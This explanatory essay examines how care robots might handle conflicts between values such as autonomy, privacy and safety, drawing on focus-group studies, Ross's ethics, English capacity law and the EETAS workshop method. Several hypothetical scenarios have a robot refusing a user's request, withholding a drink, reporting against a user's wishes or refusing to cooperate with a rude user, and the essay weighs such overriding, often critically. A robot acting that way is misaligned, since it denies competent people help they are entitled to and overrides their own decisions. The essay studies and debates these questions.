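# How Societal Ethics Can Guide Care Robots When Values Conflict

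## The task and the situations that make it hard

An assistive robot, or care robot, helps a person with daily living or health care, at home or in a care facility. Some do a single physical job, such as feeding a person who cannot use a spoon. Others fetch and carry things, help with dressing, remind people to take medicine, watch for falls, or carry a camera and a screen so that a doctor or relative can check on them remotely. *A Small Set of Ethical Challenges For Elder-care Robots* (Ramanayake and Nallur, 2022) sorts robots for older people into three groups: assistive robots that do physical work, telepresence and monitoring robots, and companion robots. The companion group includes robots that advise people on safe behaviour or restrain them from dangerous acts.

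Much of the interest in care robots comes from a shortage of human care. Draper and Sorell (2017) report in *Ethical values and social care robots for older people* that British spending on home care services fell by 19.4% between 2010/11 and 2013/14, while the number of people over 65 was rising and almost a third of them lived alone.

A nurse who steers a robot by remote control makes the moral decisions, but nobody directs an unsupervised robot as it acts, so its developers must either settle its responses in advance or give it a way to work them out on the spot. The robot can't avoid the choice by doing nothing. If it waits outside a bathroom door while someone lies on the floor inside, it puts privacy ahead of safety, whether or not anybody intended that. Calling a human, which the literature calls escalation, also has drawbacks. Ramanayake and Nallur point out that care facilities use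 robots partly to reduce their staff's workload, and that a needless alert can take a care worker away from a patient who needs her more.

Most of a care robot's day involves no conflict between values. Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022), in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, give the example of a robot that helps people dress. A human carer doing the same job asks permission, closes the curtains and checks that the room is warm, and developers can build these courtesies into the robot. The task becomes hard when values conflict, meaning that no available action fully honours every value that applies.

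### Four cases

Suppose a robot can detect whether a patient has taken her medicine. It reminds her, but she still doesn't take it. Autonomy, her authority to make decisions about her own life, is a reason to leave her alone. The reasons against doing so are beneficence, the principle of promoting a person's good, and non-maleficence, the principle of not causing or allowing avoidable harm to the person in one's care.

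The robot can log the refusal and do nothing more, or it can repeat the reminder, which at least establishes that she heard it. It can tell a relative, a carer or a doctor, but this takes away some of her privacy, meaning her control over who observes her and who learns what about her. It could go further and switch off the television until she swallows the tablet, for example, but few people would want a machine to do that. Ramanayake and Nallur make the choice depend on the medicine. If a missed dose could kill her, the robot should arguably alert someone after a few reminders. If the tablet is a painkiller, it can arguably accept her refusal.

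Ramanayake and Nallur add a condition about the patient's state of mind. They suggest that if a patient cannot make her own decisions, for instance because of dementia, the robot should perhaps always put well-being first. Law and care practice make the right to refuse depend on capacity, which is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision. The suggestion is rather crude, since capacity can vary from one decision to another, and a person with dementia may be quite able to say that she does not want a painkiller. It could also be hard for the robot to apply, because a refusal with capacity and a refusal without it can look the same to a camera.

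In the second case the person asks for something harmful. Emma is 68, an alcoholic, and too frail to fetch things for herself. Her doctor has told her to stop drinking, but she tells the robot to bring her a drink. Jack is 42, severely obese, and has lost the use of his right side after a stroke. He asks it for junk food against medical advice. Both examples come from Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015), which reports the results of an informal online poll. Respondents were more willing to let Emma have her drink if she owned the robot. In *Improving Public Engagement with Ethical Complexities of Assistive Robots*, Menon, Carta and colleagues describe the general conflict between the robot's ethical duty to obey and its ethical duty to prevent the harm that obeying will cause.

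The robot might fetch the drink, fetch it with a reminder of the doctor's advice, refuse, or refuse once or twice and then comply, as one respondent to the poll proposed. It might also report the request. This case differs from the refused tablet because the robot would supply the means of harm itself rather than only stand by, and because Emma cannot walk to the cupboard, so a refusal would amount to a prohibition. Her doctor could not impose that on a patient who could still get to a shop. Refusing her would be paternalism, which means overriding or steering a person's choice for that person's own good. A robot that pours the drink but nags about it is also acting paternalistically, though less so.

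The third case arises in the bathroom, where a user who wants to be alone may also need physical help because the floor is slippery. In Ramanayake and Nallur's version, a monitoring robot with a camera follows an elderly patient, who tells it to stay out when he bathes or uses the toilet. The robot can go in regardless, wait outside for as long as he takes, or wait for the usual length of a visit plus one standard deviation (a measure of how much the visits vary) and then enter or call a care worker. A history of falls or a failing memory would shorten the wait.

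The compromise includes a value judgement. Suppose his baths last 20 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 5 minutes, and their lengths follow a bell curve. The robot then acts at 25 minutes, one standard deviation above the average. If he falls two minutes into a bath, he lies there for 23 minutes before the robot acts. About one ordinary bath in six lasts longer than 25 minutes, and each of those ends with a machine or a stranger coming in. A longer wait would mean fewer intrusions but more time on the floor if he falls, and statistics can't determine how to weigh one against the other.

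In a related scenario by Draper and Sorell, a man's wish for privacy puts some of the burden on his family. Louis, who is 75, falls about once a week and can usually get up with the robot's help. His daughters-in-law want the robot to alert them whenever he falls, but he refuses because he does not want them rushing round each time. Once, he lay on the floor for several hours, developed a bladder infection, and needed them to sit with him for days.

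Finally, a robot's help can cause harm slowly. Bedaf, Draper and colleagues (2016), in *Can a service robot which supports independent living of older people disobey*, presented focus groups in three countries with a scenario about Marie, a 78-year-old woman with leg ulcers that heal better if she moves about. Her nurse has suggested that she walk to the kitchen with the robot and let it carry the drinks back, but walking hurts and she is afraid of falling, so she sends the robot alone. When the nurse asks, Marie says she is moving more.

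Marie's autonomy conflicts here with her independence. Draper and Sorell distinguish the two, and call people independent when they can act on their choices without significant help from others. A robot that always obeys Marie respects her autonomy but may gradually reduce her independence, until she can no longer fetch a drink herself. No single request causes this loss, so a robot that judges each request separately will find nothing wrong with any of them.

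The robot could fetch the water, fetch it and suggest a walk later, offer to go with Marie, tell the nurse, or withhold the drink until she gets up. Some of the older participants recognised that if the robot withheld the drink, she might go without and become dehydrated. Bedaf and colleagues conclude that the robot would eventually have to give in. Marie would probably learn this within a week, and withholding the drink would then do little to persuade her to get up.

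### Reasons that can be outweighed

In these cases, both of the conflicting values apply. Marie's privacy still matters when there is good reason to tell the nurse. The philosopher W. D. Ross gave the classic account of how both can apply. In *What Makes Right Acts Right?* (1930), he concluded that no single characteristic makes all right acts right. He held that there are several basic moral considerations, which he called prima facie duties.

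"Prima facie" is Latin for "at first glance", an unfortunate name, as Ross admitted, because it suggests a duty that vanishes on closer inspection. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) explains, he meant a real feature of the situation that counts for or against an act and that one must weigh against the others before reaching a verdict. Many philosophers now speak of a pro tanto reason, which counts for an action but can be outweighed. 1000-Word Philosophy's *W.D. Ross's Ethics of "Prima Facie" Duties* (2023) lists seven duties: fidelity (keeping promises), reparation, gratitude, justice, beneficence, self-improvement and non-maleficence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts five as basic, leaving out justice and self-improvement. Each duty always has some weight and none always comes first, though Ross thought that avoiding harm to people is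 in general more pressing than doing them good.

If a reason keeps its force after it is outweighed, the outweighed value should still shape how the robot acts. A robot that has to report a missed dose can still respect the patient's privacy by telling the patient about the report, informing only one other person, and leaving out everything else it recorded that day. A program that ignores privacy once health is at risk would give the robot no reason to do any of this.

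Ross's list includes neither autonomy nor privacy, so it needs additions before it fits a care home. Townsend and colleagues note that documents on ethics commonly use four themes from medical ethics (beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice), which drop some of Ross's entries and add autonomy as a separate principle. The main thing that carries over from Ross is the structure, which has several considerations and no fixed ranking.

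### Principles, rules and actions

A principle is a general moral consideration that applies in many settings and does not by itself determine what to do. A rule is specific enough for a robot to follow. It has a trigger, a response and any exceptions. An action is what the robot does on one occasion.

Townsend and colleagues illustrate the difference with dignity in adult care. According to the British guidance they cite, dignity requires, among other things, respect for the personal and social identity of people who use care services. A rule that serves this requirement might be that the robot should address the user by the title and name the user has chosen, unless the user has since asked for another. The action is the robot saying "Good morning, Professor Adeyemi."

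Problems can occur at each level separately. If the robot mispronounces her name, the action has failed but the rule is fine. If she hears "Professor" forty times a day and finds it ridiculous, the rule needs an exception. Someone who thinks titles have no place in a home where everyone needs help with the toilet disagrees about what dignity means, and better speech software can't resolve that disagreement.

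One principle also supports many rules, which may conflict. Townsend and colleagues derive from dignity, among other things, that a robot should let people do what they prefer to do for themselves, such as making their own tea, and that carers should enable people to use the skills they have. Marie is able to get her own water but does not want to. Dignity is therefore a reason both to bring her the water and to encourage her to get up. Rules also capture only certain key features of the principle behind them, as Townsend and colleagues say of privacy.

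### Two senses of "societal ethics"

Menon and colleagues want the public to understand how "societal ethics" can guide what assistive robots do. The phrase has two meanings that are easy to confuse.

Societal ethics can mean the moral norms that members of a society in fact hold and act on, including those in its laws and professional codes. This is the ordinary meaning, and such norms can be studied by asking people, watching them and reading statutes. They differ from place to place. Menon and colleagues contrast British discussion of AI ethics, which emphasizes human autonomy and individual decision making, with Chinese discussion, where the preference is for strong, binding regulation.

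Societal ethics can also mean the norms that a society could justify to its members, including those who are worse off under them. If nearly every adult in a town thinks that children are entitled to know how a frail parent spends the day, then the town's ethics in the first sense requires the robot to send Louis's sons a daily report. But the number of people who hold that view doesn't settle whether the report could be justified to Louis. Townsend and colleagues include both meanings in their definition of the norms that interest them, joining a phrase about what we morally ought to do and a phrase about customary rules in groups with an "or".

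Ross treated the moral convictions of thoughtful and well-educated people as the data of ethics, much as observations are the data of a science. He held that one should discard a conviction when it conflicts with others that stand up better to reflection. On that view, moral inquiry starts from what people believe but can reach a different conclusion. A survey result establishes the preferred behaviour, meaning what people think the robot should do, but someone still has to argue that the robot should do it. How far opinion can support such an obligation is a separate question.

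### Why a ready-made theory does not settle the matter

Programming a robot with a moral theory such as utilitarianism, which judges acts by the good they produce, would not avoid these difficulties. In the bathroom case, the robot would need to know the probability of a fall and to measure on one scale the harm of each minute on the floor, the distress of an intrusion and the resulting loss of trust. Nobody has those figures for a particular man on a particular morning. The version of utilitarianism that Ross mainly opposed, which G. E. Moore and Hastings Rashdall defended, recognises several goods, so its followers must also say how much of one is worth how much of another, which is the problem the theory was meant to solve.

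Ross also objected that utilitarians look only forward. When people decide whether to keep a promise, they think much more about having made it than about the consequences of keeping it. Some participants in Draper and Sorell's focus groups reasoned similarly. They assumed that the user had agreed to certain terms before the robot arrived, and they treated that agreement as a reason in its own right when deciding what the robot should be allowed to do.

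Immanuel Kant's ethics has the opposite attraction. It contains principles without exceptions, which programmers like. Kant held that lying is always wrong, even to a murderer who asks where your friend is hiding. Ross thought this clearly did not fit moral life. Even if we accept the rule, it gives limited help with Marie. It forbids the robot to lie if the nurse asks whether Marie has been walking, but it does not settle whether the robot should have been counting her steps, or should volunteer the count when nobody asks.

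A list of principles avoids the disagreement between ethical theories, but the principles can still conflict. Menon and colleagues assembled nine from standards, guidance and academic papers, including that the system obeys human commands and that it promotes human long-term health. Emma's request brings these two into conflict, and the list does not specify which takes priority. Menon and colleagues expect that different parts of the population may well agree on the principles but disagree about which should come first in a given situation. Townsend and colleagues likewise think moral philosophers have converged on a fairly small set of basic principles, and that it is harder to derive standards that informed users would accept for a specific setting. Deriving them, they say, always involves judgement and may lead people to revise the principle they started from.

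That leaves work for developers to do together with users, carers, lawyers and others. In order, and with the bathroom as the example, they have to:

1. Decide whose norms count: the man in the bath, his family, his paid carers or the wider public.
2. Find the conflicts before the robot meets them, by going through what it can do and asking which values each function might offend.
3. Ask people what they want the robot to do when he has been in there too long.
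4. Write the answer as a rule, with a trigger (25 minutes, say), a response and exceptions.
5. Check the rule against the others, for instance one that forbids the camera wherever someone is undressed.
6. Decide what to leave open, for the robot to weigh at the time or for a human to judge.
7. Test the behaviour with the people who will live with it, and revise it.

The order is not strict. Townsend and colleagues' procedure covers the middle of this list, and they send each refined rule back for another round of objections because an exception that fixes one problem can easily create another.

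## Deciding whose norms count

When Louis falls, the robot could follow his wishes, or those of his daughters-in-law, or of the paid carers who visit him, or of the wider public, whose taxes may have paid for the robot. It could also follow the codes that bind nurses and care workers, or do only what the law requires. These sources often agree, but when they don't, developers need a reason to prefer one over another.

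Louis has the most obvious claim. The robot is in his home, it records his daily life, and he bears most of the consequences of its mistakes. His claim weakens if he cannot make the decision, or if someone else bears the burden of his choice. After he spent hours on the floor, his daughters-in-law took turns sitting with him. *Care, Monitoring, and Companionship* (Jenkins and Draper, 2015) reports how people reacted to this in focus groups run by ACCOMPANY, a European project to develop a robot companion for older people living at home. One older participant thought Louis owed his daughters-in-law something in return, since they also brought him food, cleaned and did his laundry.

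Relatives can therefore appeal to the work they do, but their motives are open to doubt. Louis plays poker online through the robot, and his family wants to reprogram it to stop him. Some paid carers suspected that the family was protecting its inheritance. Some older participants were more sympathetic to the family. One imagined Louis losing his house, which would make his gambling the family's problem too. Relatives may also differ in standing. Jenkins and Draper found that genetic relatedness seemed to affect how participants ranked the carers.

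Paid carers have looked after many people and must divide their time fairly among them, which Louis and his family don't have to think about. They also have a stake in how much work the robot saves or creates, and in what it records about them. One Dutch carer in the ACCOMPANY groups feared that someone could program such a robot to turn against the carer. Members of the wider public have no inheritance or workload at stake, but they pay for the robot where the state provides it, and most will never live with one.

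Professional codes draw on long experience with patients who refuse care or fall, and anyone can look them up. But they apply to people in a particular role, and a care robot has no settled role. ACCOMPANY participants treated it as a servant, a companion or an extension of the health service, depending on the scenario. They expected it to obey when they saw it as a servant, but when it seemed more like a nurse, some objected to it suggesting a game of poker, because a nurse would not do that. Developers therefore have to decide what the robot is for before they can choose which code to borrow from.

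The law already binds everyone, elected legislatures make much of it, and courts can correct how it is applied. But it mostly sets limits and leaves many choices open within them.

### What capacity law already settles

In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 governs decisions on behalf of people aged 16 and over who may be unable to decide for themselves. Carers must assume that a person has capacity unless someone shows, on the balance of probabilities, that he lacks it. Before concluding that he can't decide, they must take all practicable steps to help him do so. They may not infer incapacity merely from an unwise decision, or merely from his age or appearance.

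Under the Act, a person lacks capacity for a decision if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves him unable to do any one of four things: understand the relevant information, retain it for long enough, use or weigh it, or communicate the decision. The test applies to a particular decision at a particular time. If he fails it, others must act in his best interests. They must consider his past and present wishes, his beliefs and values, and the views of those who care for him, and look for a less restrictive way to achieve the same purpose. A carer may restrain him only to prevent harm to him, and only in proportion to how likely and serious that harm is.

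For human carers, this answers part of the question about the refused tablet, but not whether anyone should call the patient's doctor. If she has capacity, a nurse may not make her swallow the tablet, even if missing it could kill her. Separate rules cover treatment for mental disorder under the Mental Health Act 1983.

The law gives less help with Emma's drink. The right to refuse treatment does not include a right to have someone fetch whisky, so a carer who declines to pour it has not overridden any right under the Act. Nor does the Act determine how long a robot should wait outside a bathroom, but it does distinguish between a conscious man and an unconscious one. If he is conscious and shouts that he is fine, he has made a decision, and others must presume that he was able to make it. If he is unconscious, he has no capacity at that moment, so others must act in his best interests and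 consider his earlier request for privacy among his wishes.

Applying the test is harder for a robot. The Act protects carers from liability if they took reasonable steps to establish whether the person had capacity and reasonably believed the person lacked it. Parliament wrote that protection for people, who can talk to the patient and form a view. A developer who wants a robot to treat some refusals differently would need a human to assess the user's capacity beforehand, separately for medicines, alcohol and going out alone. Without such an assessment, a robot consistent with the Act would accept a refusal as valid. If it treated every refused tablet as a sign of confusion, it would reverse the legal presumption that people have capacity.

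### What older people and their carers said

The ACCOMPANY project's ethicists started from theory and proposed six values for a robot in an older person's home: autonomy, safety, independence, privacy, enablement (helping someone acquire or regain everyday abilities) and social connectedness (regular contact with other people). They argued that autonomy should have priority when these values conflict, then checked whether the people concerned agreed.

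The project held 21 focus groups in France, the Netherlands and the UK, with 123 participants: 55 older people aged 62 to 95, 30 informal carers such as relatives and friends, and 38 formal (paid) carers. Most participants came from user panels that the project had already set up. All the groups discussed the same four scenarios. Besides Marie and Louis, these featured Frank and Nina. Frank is an isolated 89-year-old whose daughter wants the robot to introduce him to an online fishing forum. Nina, who is 70 and has recovered from a stroke, is rude to her daughter and carers, and her robot refuses to cooperate when she is rude.

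In *What asking potential users about ethical values adds to our understanding*, Draper, Sorell and colleagues report that nobody in the nine groups of older people used the word "autonomy". But participants often said that it was the person's own life, or that nobody should treat a woman of 70 like a naughty child. Some added a condition much like the legal one, noting that the people in the scenarios were of "sound mind".

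The participants respected autonomy but still accepted a good deal of pressure. Many thought it acceptable to encourage Frank to try the forum, provided he could reject it afterwards. A French participant suggested pretending to press the wrong button, so that he would see the forum as if by accident. Some distinguished between steering a person and stopping him. For example, they accepted replacing Louis's crutches with a walking frame because he could still walk. The Dutch groups valued politeness more than the others did, even towards a machine, and were more willing to let the robot correct Nina. A British participant, however, thought that having to say "please" to get a cup of tea would be infantilising.

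The three groups of participants also handled conflict differently. Older people looked for compromises and, if they found none, tended to let the older person's wishes prevail. Informal carers relied on persuasion and accepted that they might have to give in. Formal carers preferred to negotiate and conceded less. One British carer would have told Louis that accepting the fall alert was the least he could do if he wanted their support at home.

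The groups largely agreed about falls, however. Participants in all of them tended to put autonomy above every value except safety, and they mostly felt that the robot should call for help after a fall, whatever the user had said. Most would first give the user time to get up. They would let him choose, within narrow limits, how long the robot waited, and perhaps whom it called, but would not let him switch off the alert. A Dutch carer suggested that the robot call for help after the user had spent ten minutes in the same spot. Participants did not agree on a threshold, and spoke vaguely of the point at which he would come to harm without help.

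The project's researchers wrote the scenarios to bring out conflicts between values they had already chosen, so the fact that participants mentioned those values and added no others is weak evidence for the list. The result on safety is more persuasive because it went against the priority the researchers had proposed. Because the research was qualitative, they did not count how many people held each view.

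Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, asked people at a Swiss nursing home about a robot with a much narrower job. It would find residents, remind them of therapy sessions and walk them there. The 23 participants were five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. The researchers held two focus groups, as well as interviews in which people chose the three most important of 14 values for each of the robot's six tasks.

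All the groups agreed that a resident who refuses therapy should have the final decision. All except the residents also wanted the robot to try to motivate the person first, as therapists at the home do at least twice. Autonomy therefore outranked care, although participants mentioned safety more often than autonomy overall. Zhong and Schmiedel suggest this is because autonomy came up mainly when someone refused therapy, while safety mattered throughout. How often people mention a value is therefore a poor guide to whether they think it should prevail.

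The agreement did not extend to the walk back. Some residents wanted to return to their rooms alone. One caregiver objected that some of them can't assess the danger, may have an accident, and are then hard for staff to find. The caregiver concluded that safety comes first. Part of this objection concerns capacity. If a resident cannot weigh the risk of walking alone, English law would also base the decision on his best interests rather than his choice. The time staff spend searching for him is a separate complaint, which would apply even if he clearly had capacity.

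Zhong and Schmiedel propose that the robot negotiate with the resident, accept his decision, and then notify the staff so that they can intervene. This leaves the difficult decision to a human, but the resident loses some privacy, and a nurse may still intervene after the robot has accepted his decision. The groups also used the same words for different things. For example, residents associated respect with recognition of their rights and decisions, while two of the three relatives wanted the robot to be polite but show some authority.

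Zhong and Schmiedel also describe an earlier study in which Kim and colleagues asked caregivers and medical staff about two cases much like those of the tablet and the bathroom. The two groups made similar decisions about an older person who ignores reminders to take medicine, but they disagreed about a bathroom camera used to detect falls. The medical staff worried about dignity and thought the filming should stop when the person asked, while the caregivers considered it necessary for their work. The designers then reduced the intrusion by developing software that analyses the movement of the person's joints and does not store the pictures, but this doesn't settle which group was right.

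Comparisons between countries are rarer. Londoño, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots*, recruited 298 people with healthcare experience through an online platform, 152 in the United States and 146 in Mexico and Chile. Participants watched videos of four robots, which delivered supplies, helped patients into bed, measured vital signs, or helped people walk. They rated each robot on seven-point scales and could comment on its ethics.

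Average ethical ratings were high everywhere, from about 5.8 to 6.5, and the difference between the US and Latin American groups explained only about 1% of the variation. The groups differed more in whether they intended to use the robots. Participants in Mexico and Chile rated the robots more favourably on most scales but were less likely to say they would use them, perhaps because of cost. The groups also interpreted some shared concerns differently. When participants in Mexico and Chile discussed fairness, they mostly meant who could afford a robot, while Americans tended to mean biased algorithms.

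Developers can't tell from these ratings how people want a robot to behave when a patient's wishes conflict with her safety, because nobody in the study had to choose between the two. The comparison also pools Mexico with Chile and can't separate the effects of country from those of language. It is mainly useful for writing questions for other countries. If people were asked whether a robot should be "fair", they would agree that it should, but their answers wouldn't show what they mean by the word.

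### From approval to obligation

Suppose a well-run survey finds that 80% of people want the robot to call for help when someone has been on the floor for ten minutes. Developers need a further premise to show that the robot should do so, such as the claim that whatever most people approve of is right.

That premise is false because even well-informed majorities can be wrong. In the early 1960s most American doctors preferred not to tell patients they had cancer, but by the late 1970s nearly all preferred to tell them. A robot programmed to follow the earlier majority's view would have helped hide the diagnosis.

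Approval can also rest on prejudice. Liedo (2024), in *Navigating autonomy, privacy, and ageism in robot home care with aged users*, uses the term "masked ageism" for stereotypes concealed by good intentions, such as assuming that all older people want the same help or need the same protection. There are hints of this in the ACCOMPANY groups. Carers tended to regard older people as stubborn and expected them to have trouble accepting a robot, but the older participants did not object to its presence and talked about how it should behave. Developers can test for this bias by changing the age in the question. If respondents would let Jack, who is 42, switch off an alert but would not let Louis, who is 75, do so at the same risk, they need a reason other than age.

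A single rule also overrides the other 20%, who may care most about being left alone. Many of the people who outvote them will never live with the robot, so they get the reassurance of its alerts without having a stranger come into their bathroom because of one.

Overriding a minority is often avoidable, because many decisions don't require a vote. In the Swiss home, one resident was content for the robot to knock and come in, while another wanted it to wait for permission. The robot can follow each resident's preference at their own door. A common rule is needed only where one person's setting affects others, as in a shared corridor or in the use of staff time.

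Defenders of societal ethics can offer several better premises than "the majority is right". One is that some norms exist only because people accept them. For example, the Swiss residents wanted the robot to overtake them on the left and to signal as it did so. If they expect that, the robot should do it, because the correct side depends only on what people expect. But the harm to a man lying on a hard floor doesn't depend on any convention, so this premise is a much better reason to follow people's norms about manners than their norms about responding to falls.

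Another premise is that a fair procedure can give a decision authority without proving it correct. People will probably keep disagreeing about Louis, but the robot has to do something when the ten minutes are up. If those affected took part in the decision, heard one another's reasons and can reopen the question later, even those who lost have some reason to accept the result, as they do after an election. Such a procedure still cannot take some things away from a person. A fair vote among Louis's neighbours, for example, would not give them the power to medicate him.

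In the method that the philosopher John Rawls called reflective equilibrium, people adjust their judgements about cases and their general principles until the two fit together. When this method is used with surveys, the answers have the same role that considered convictions have for Ross. The ACCOMPANY researchers worked roughly this way, keeping autonomy as the leading value but giving safety more weight after hearing the groups.

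The researchers did not adopt every view they heard. One formal carer liked the idea that patients "cannot cheat" about their treatment if the robot reports to the doctor. The researchers rejected this, arguing that other adults are free to mislead their doctors and older people should not lose that freedom because they need a robot. Counting opinions could not have produced that argument. But the method depends heavily on who uses it, since someone who started from the carers' convictions might reach an equally consistent view that put safety first.

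These replies support treating approval as a reason that other reasons can outweigh, but none of them shows that approval alone creates an obligation. Approval counts for more when the people who approve understand the situation and will live with the result, and for less when they would be restricting only other people.

### Whether a robot may overrule a competent person

The ACCOMPANY groups supported a fall alert that users cannot switch off, which conflicts with Liedo's view that home robots should never act paternalistically towards competent older adults. Liedo developed this view for ROB-IN, a publicly funded Spanish project to build a robot for people who live at home and are not dependent on others. Liedo prefers a partly objective account of well-being, as an expansion of a person's possibilities for pleasure and health, and does not assume that users always know what is good for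 them. Following the ethicist Aimee van Wynsberghe, Liedo weighs users' preferences against reasoned values of care. The question is who may act when a user's choice conflicts with her well-being.

If a woman with high blood pressure keeps salting her food, a relative might be justified in trying to take the salt away. Liedo argues that a care robot would not be, and draws on a point made by the philosopher Tsung-Hsing Ho. A parent may forbid a child to eat more sweets, but a stranger in the street has much less standing to do so, even if the stranger is right. Permission to interfere depends partly on a kind of relationship that a robot cannot have. Liedo adds that the robot doesn't need to make such decisions, because the user should still have relatives and health professionals around her who can. The robot may take part in an intervention that humans have decided on, which then has to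 meet the ethical standards for human paternalism.

Part of the case for limited intervention comes from older people themselves. Draper and colleagues found that they generally presumed a robot in the home should be something of a safety net, even if the user would rather it were not. Jenkins and Draper conclude that carers can limit autonomy in the short term to protect it in the longer term. If Louis lies on the floor long enough, he may lose the ability to live at home and, with it, many other choices. On its own, this argument permits too much, since it would also justify withholding Emma's drink or Jack's junk food for years. It is more plausible in an emergency, when serious harm is imminent and the only interference is one telephone call.

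Part of the disagreement disappears if the robot first asks Louis whether he wants help. If he doesn't answer, he isn't currently refusing help, so the robot has no present refusal to override. John Stuart Mill held that we may seize a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because he presumably does not want to fall into the river. The same reasoning justifies calling for help when a man on the floor doesn't answer, and this seems compatible with Liedo's position.

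The hard case is when Louis clearly says he wants nobody called. Liedo uses Gerald Dworkin's definition of paternalism, which is interfering with someone exclusively for that person's own good. The robot therefore acts paternalistically if it alerts his daughters-in-law for his sake, but not if it alerts them to spare them several days of nursing. Breaching his privacy for that second reason still needs justification, and the justification is weaker if a paid call centre could respond instead. This is a good reason to let him choose whom the robot calls.

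Competent people can withdraw their consent to care, so developers cannot avoid the problem just by getting his agreement when the robot arrives, even though the robot would then be carrying out his own earlier decision. Draper and colleagues conclude that nobody should compel an unwilling user to cooperate, but that the provider could reasonably take the robot away. They regard this as consistent with autonomy, which does not protect people from difficult decisions or their consequences.

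How freely Louis can make that decision depends on what would happen to him without the robot. One older British participant thought Marie should give the robot some attention because she had chosen to have it, but assumed nobody had told her to choose between the robot and going into care. An informal carer in another group wanted users to sign an agreement that they were taking the robot instead of going into a care home. If Louis signed on those terms, his signature is much weaker evidence that he accepts the alert.

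## Finding the conflicts and discussing them in workshops

Before the robot arrives, nobody can ask Louis to accept a fall alert unless someone has imagined him on the floor, refusing help. Developers need to find such conflicts while the robot is still a design, when they can drop a function or change a sensor cheaply. But at that stage there may be no robot to show anyone, and most people who give or receive care have never read a technical specification.

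*EETAS* (Ethical Trade-offs in Autonomous Systems), a 2022 paper by Menon, Carta and Foerster, proposed a workshop that requires neither a finished robot nor technical knowledge. Participants invent situations in which a planned robot's values conflict, then discuss what the robot should do. Menon and colleagues later revised the process and added an online version, DEETAS, for people who cannot or would rather not attend a workshop.

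### Describing the robot and its principles

Before the workshop, the developers write a plain description of what the robot will do. The robot might remind people to take medicine, warn them that the oven is on and chat with them. Participants will soon ask about details the developers haven't decided, such as whether the robot speaks its reminders or shows them on a screen. The facilitator keeps these questions as starting points for scenarios. For example, whether a reminder is spoken matters more when a visitor is in the room to hear it.

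The facilitator and the developers also draw up a list of principles. The nine that Menon and colleagues suggest as a starting point are that the robot:

- promotes human physical safety
- obeys human commands
- promotes affinity with its user
- maintains data privacy
- is accurate
- is fair
- maintains human autonomy
- promotes human long-term health
- does not attempt to deceive.

Teams may add values to the list, and for a care robot they probably should. The list covers privacy only for data, but the man in the bath may object to a camera or a stranger seeing him even if nobody records anything. It also omits independence, so Marie's case would appear as a conflict between obedience and long-term health, which leaves out her growing need for help.

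Obedience can conflict with autonomy, even though the two look like the same principle. In one of the scenarios that Menon and colleagues filmed for DEETAS, a woman asks the robot to keep managing her health so that she doesn't have to take responsibility for it. If the robot obeys, it takes over decisions that she would otherwise make herself.

### Finding scenarios with guidewords

The participants work in teams of four to ten. In the first phase, each team writes scenarios in which at least two principles conflict. The team can start by asking who might use a function, who might suffer from it, and when the user might prefer to do without it. Or it can go through a list of guidewords.

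Guidewords come from the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, which engineers use to find dangers in chemical plants and other complex systems. A team with different specialisms divides the plant into sections and uses simple guidewords, such as "more", "less" and "reverse", to ask what would happen if something in each section departed from the design. For a pipe, they would consider more flow than intended, less flow, or flow in the wrong direction. The guidewords help the team consider departures they might otherwise miss.

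In EETAS, the teams apply five guidewords to principles. "Too much" means the robot honours a principle for too many people, in too many circumstances or to too great an extent, and "not enough" means the opposite. "Uniformly" means the robot treats everyone the same when they need different treatment. "Inconsistently" means it varies the treatment when people need it to stay the same. "Unequally" means it performs its function only for some people or only in some circumstances.

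Suppose a robot in a care home reminds residents to take their medicine and can report missed doses to a nurse. The five words might lead a team to these scenarios:

| Guideword | Principle | Scenario | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too much | Long-term health | The robot repeats the reminder every five minutes, although the resident has told it to stop. | Health against obedience and autonomy |
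| Not enough | Data privacy | The robot names the drug aloud in front of a visitor, because the resident often misses messages on its screen. | Privacy against health |
| Uniformly | Fairness | The robot reports everyone's missed doses, including those of residents who only take painkillers. | Fairness against privacy and autonomy |
| Inconsistently | Affinity | The robot skips reminders when a resident is irritable, to stay on good terms with her. | Affinity against health |
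| Unequally | Autonomy | The robot accepts a refusal only from residents who have no diagnosis of dementia. | Health against autonomy and fairness |

The law on capacity already helps with the last of these, but the team would still have to discuss the other four.

Some bad outcomes involve no conflict. If the robot reminds a resident to take a drug that her doctor stopped last week, it has made a mistake, and no principle on the list supports what it did. Engineers can correct such a mistake without asking anyone which value matters more. Menon and colleagues recommend that the facilitator check that each scenario produced with guidewords contains a real conflict.

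A full search takes a long time. With eight principles and five guidewords, a team has 40 combinations to consider for each function. The researchers' description of the robot in the pilot study listed at least six functions, which makes at least 240 combinations. The teams had 20 to 35 minutes to write their scenarios, which would have allowed less than nine seconds per combination. Menon, Carta and Foerster left the guidewords out of the pilot for lack of time, so its results provide no evidence that guidewords reveal conflicts people would miss in an ordinary discussion. Developers who want to use them would need several sessions or have to start with the riskiest functions.

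### Exchanging the scenarios

In the second phase, the teams form pairs and swap scenarios. Each team then answers three questions about every scenario it receives:

1. Is the scenario valid, given what the robot can do?
2. What is the team's preferred behaviour for the robot, considering the principles at stake?
3. Would any constraints on the robot's design, functions or surroundings lead the team to accept a different behaviour?

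If the two teams disagree about whether a scenario is valid, they can discard it. In an example from Menon and colleagues, the user asks the robot not to remind her about her medication today because she doesn't want to take it. A team might prefer the robot to say nothing more until tomorrow. The team might also accept one more reminder in the evening, if someone had explained this to her when the robot arrived. Or the team might accept an alert to the nurse, but only for drugs that are dangerous to miss.

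The facilitator can prompt the teams to think about such conditions by asking whether they would accept another behaviour if users knew about it beforehand, whether the person who benefits has a moral right to benefit, and whether the answer would change in another place or with other users. The 2022 version also included a question about whether the trade-off suited the goals and strategy of the organisation designing the robot. The later version leaves this out, which seems sensible, since a company's strategy is no reason for a patient to accept a robot reporting to her doctor.

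The conditions may be more useful to developers than the preferred behaviour. For instance, if the robot can't recognise which tablet the user has refused, the developers need to know what the team would accept instead. The answers can also suggest exceptions to include in the rules.

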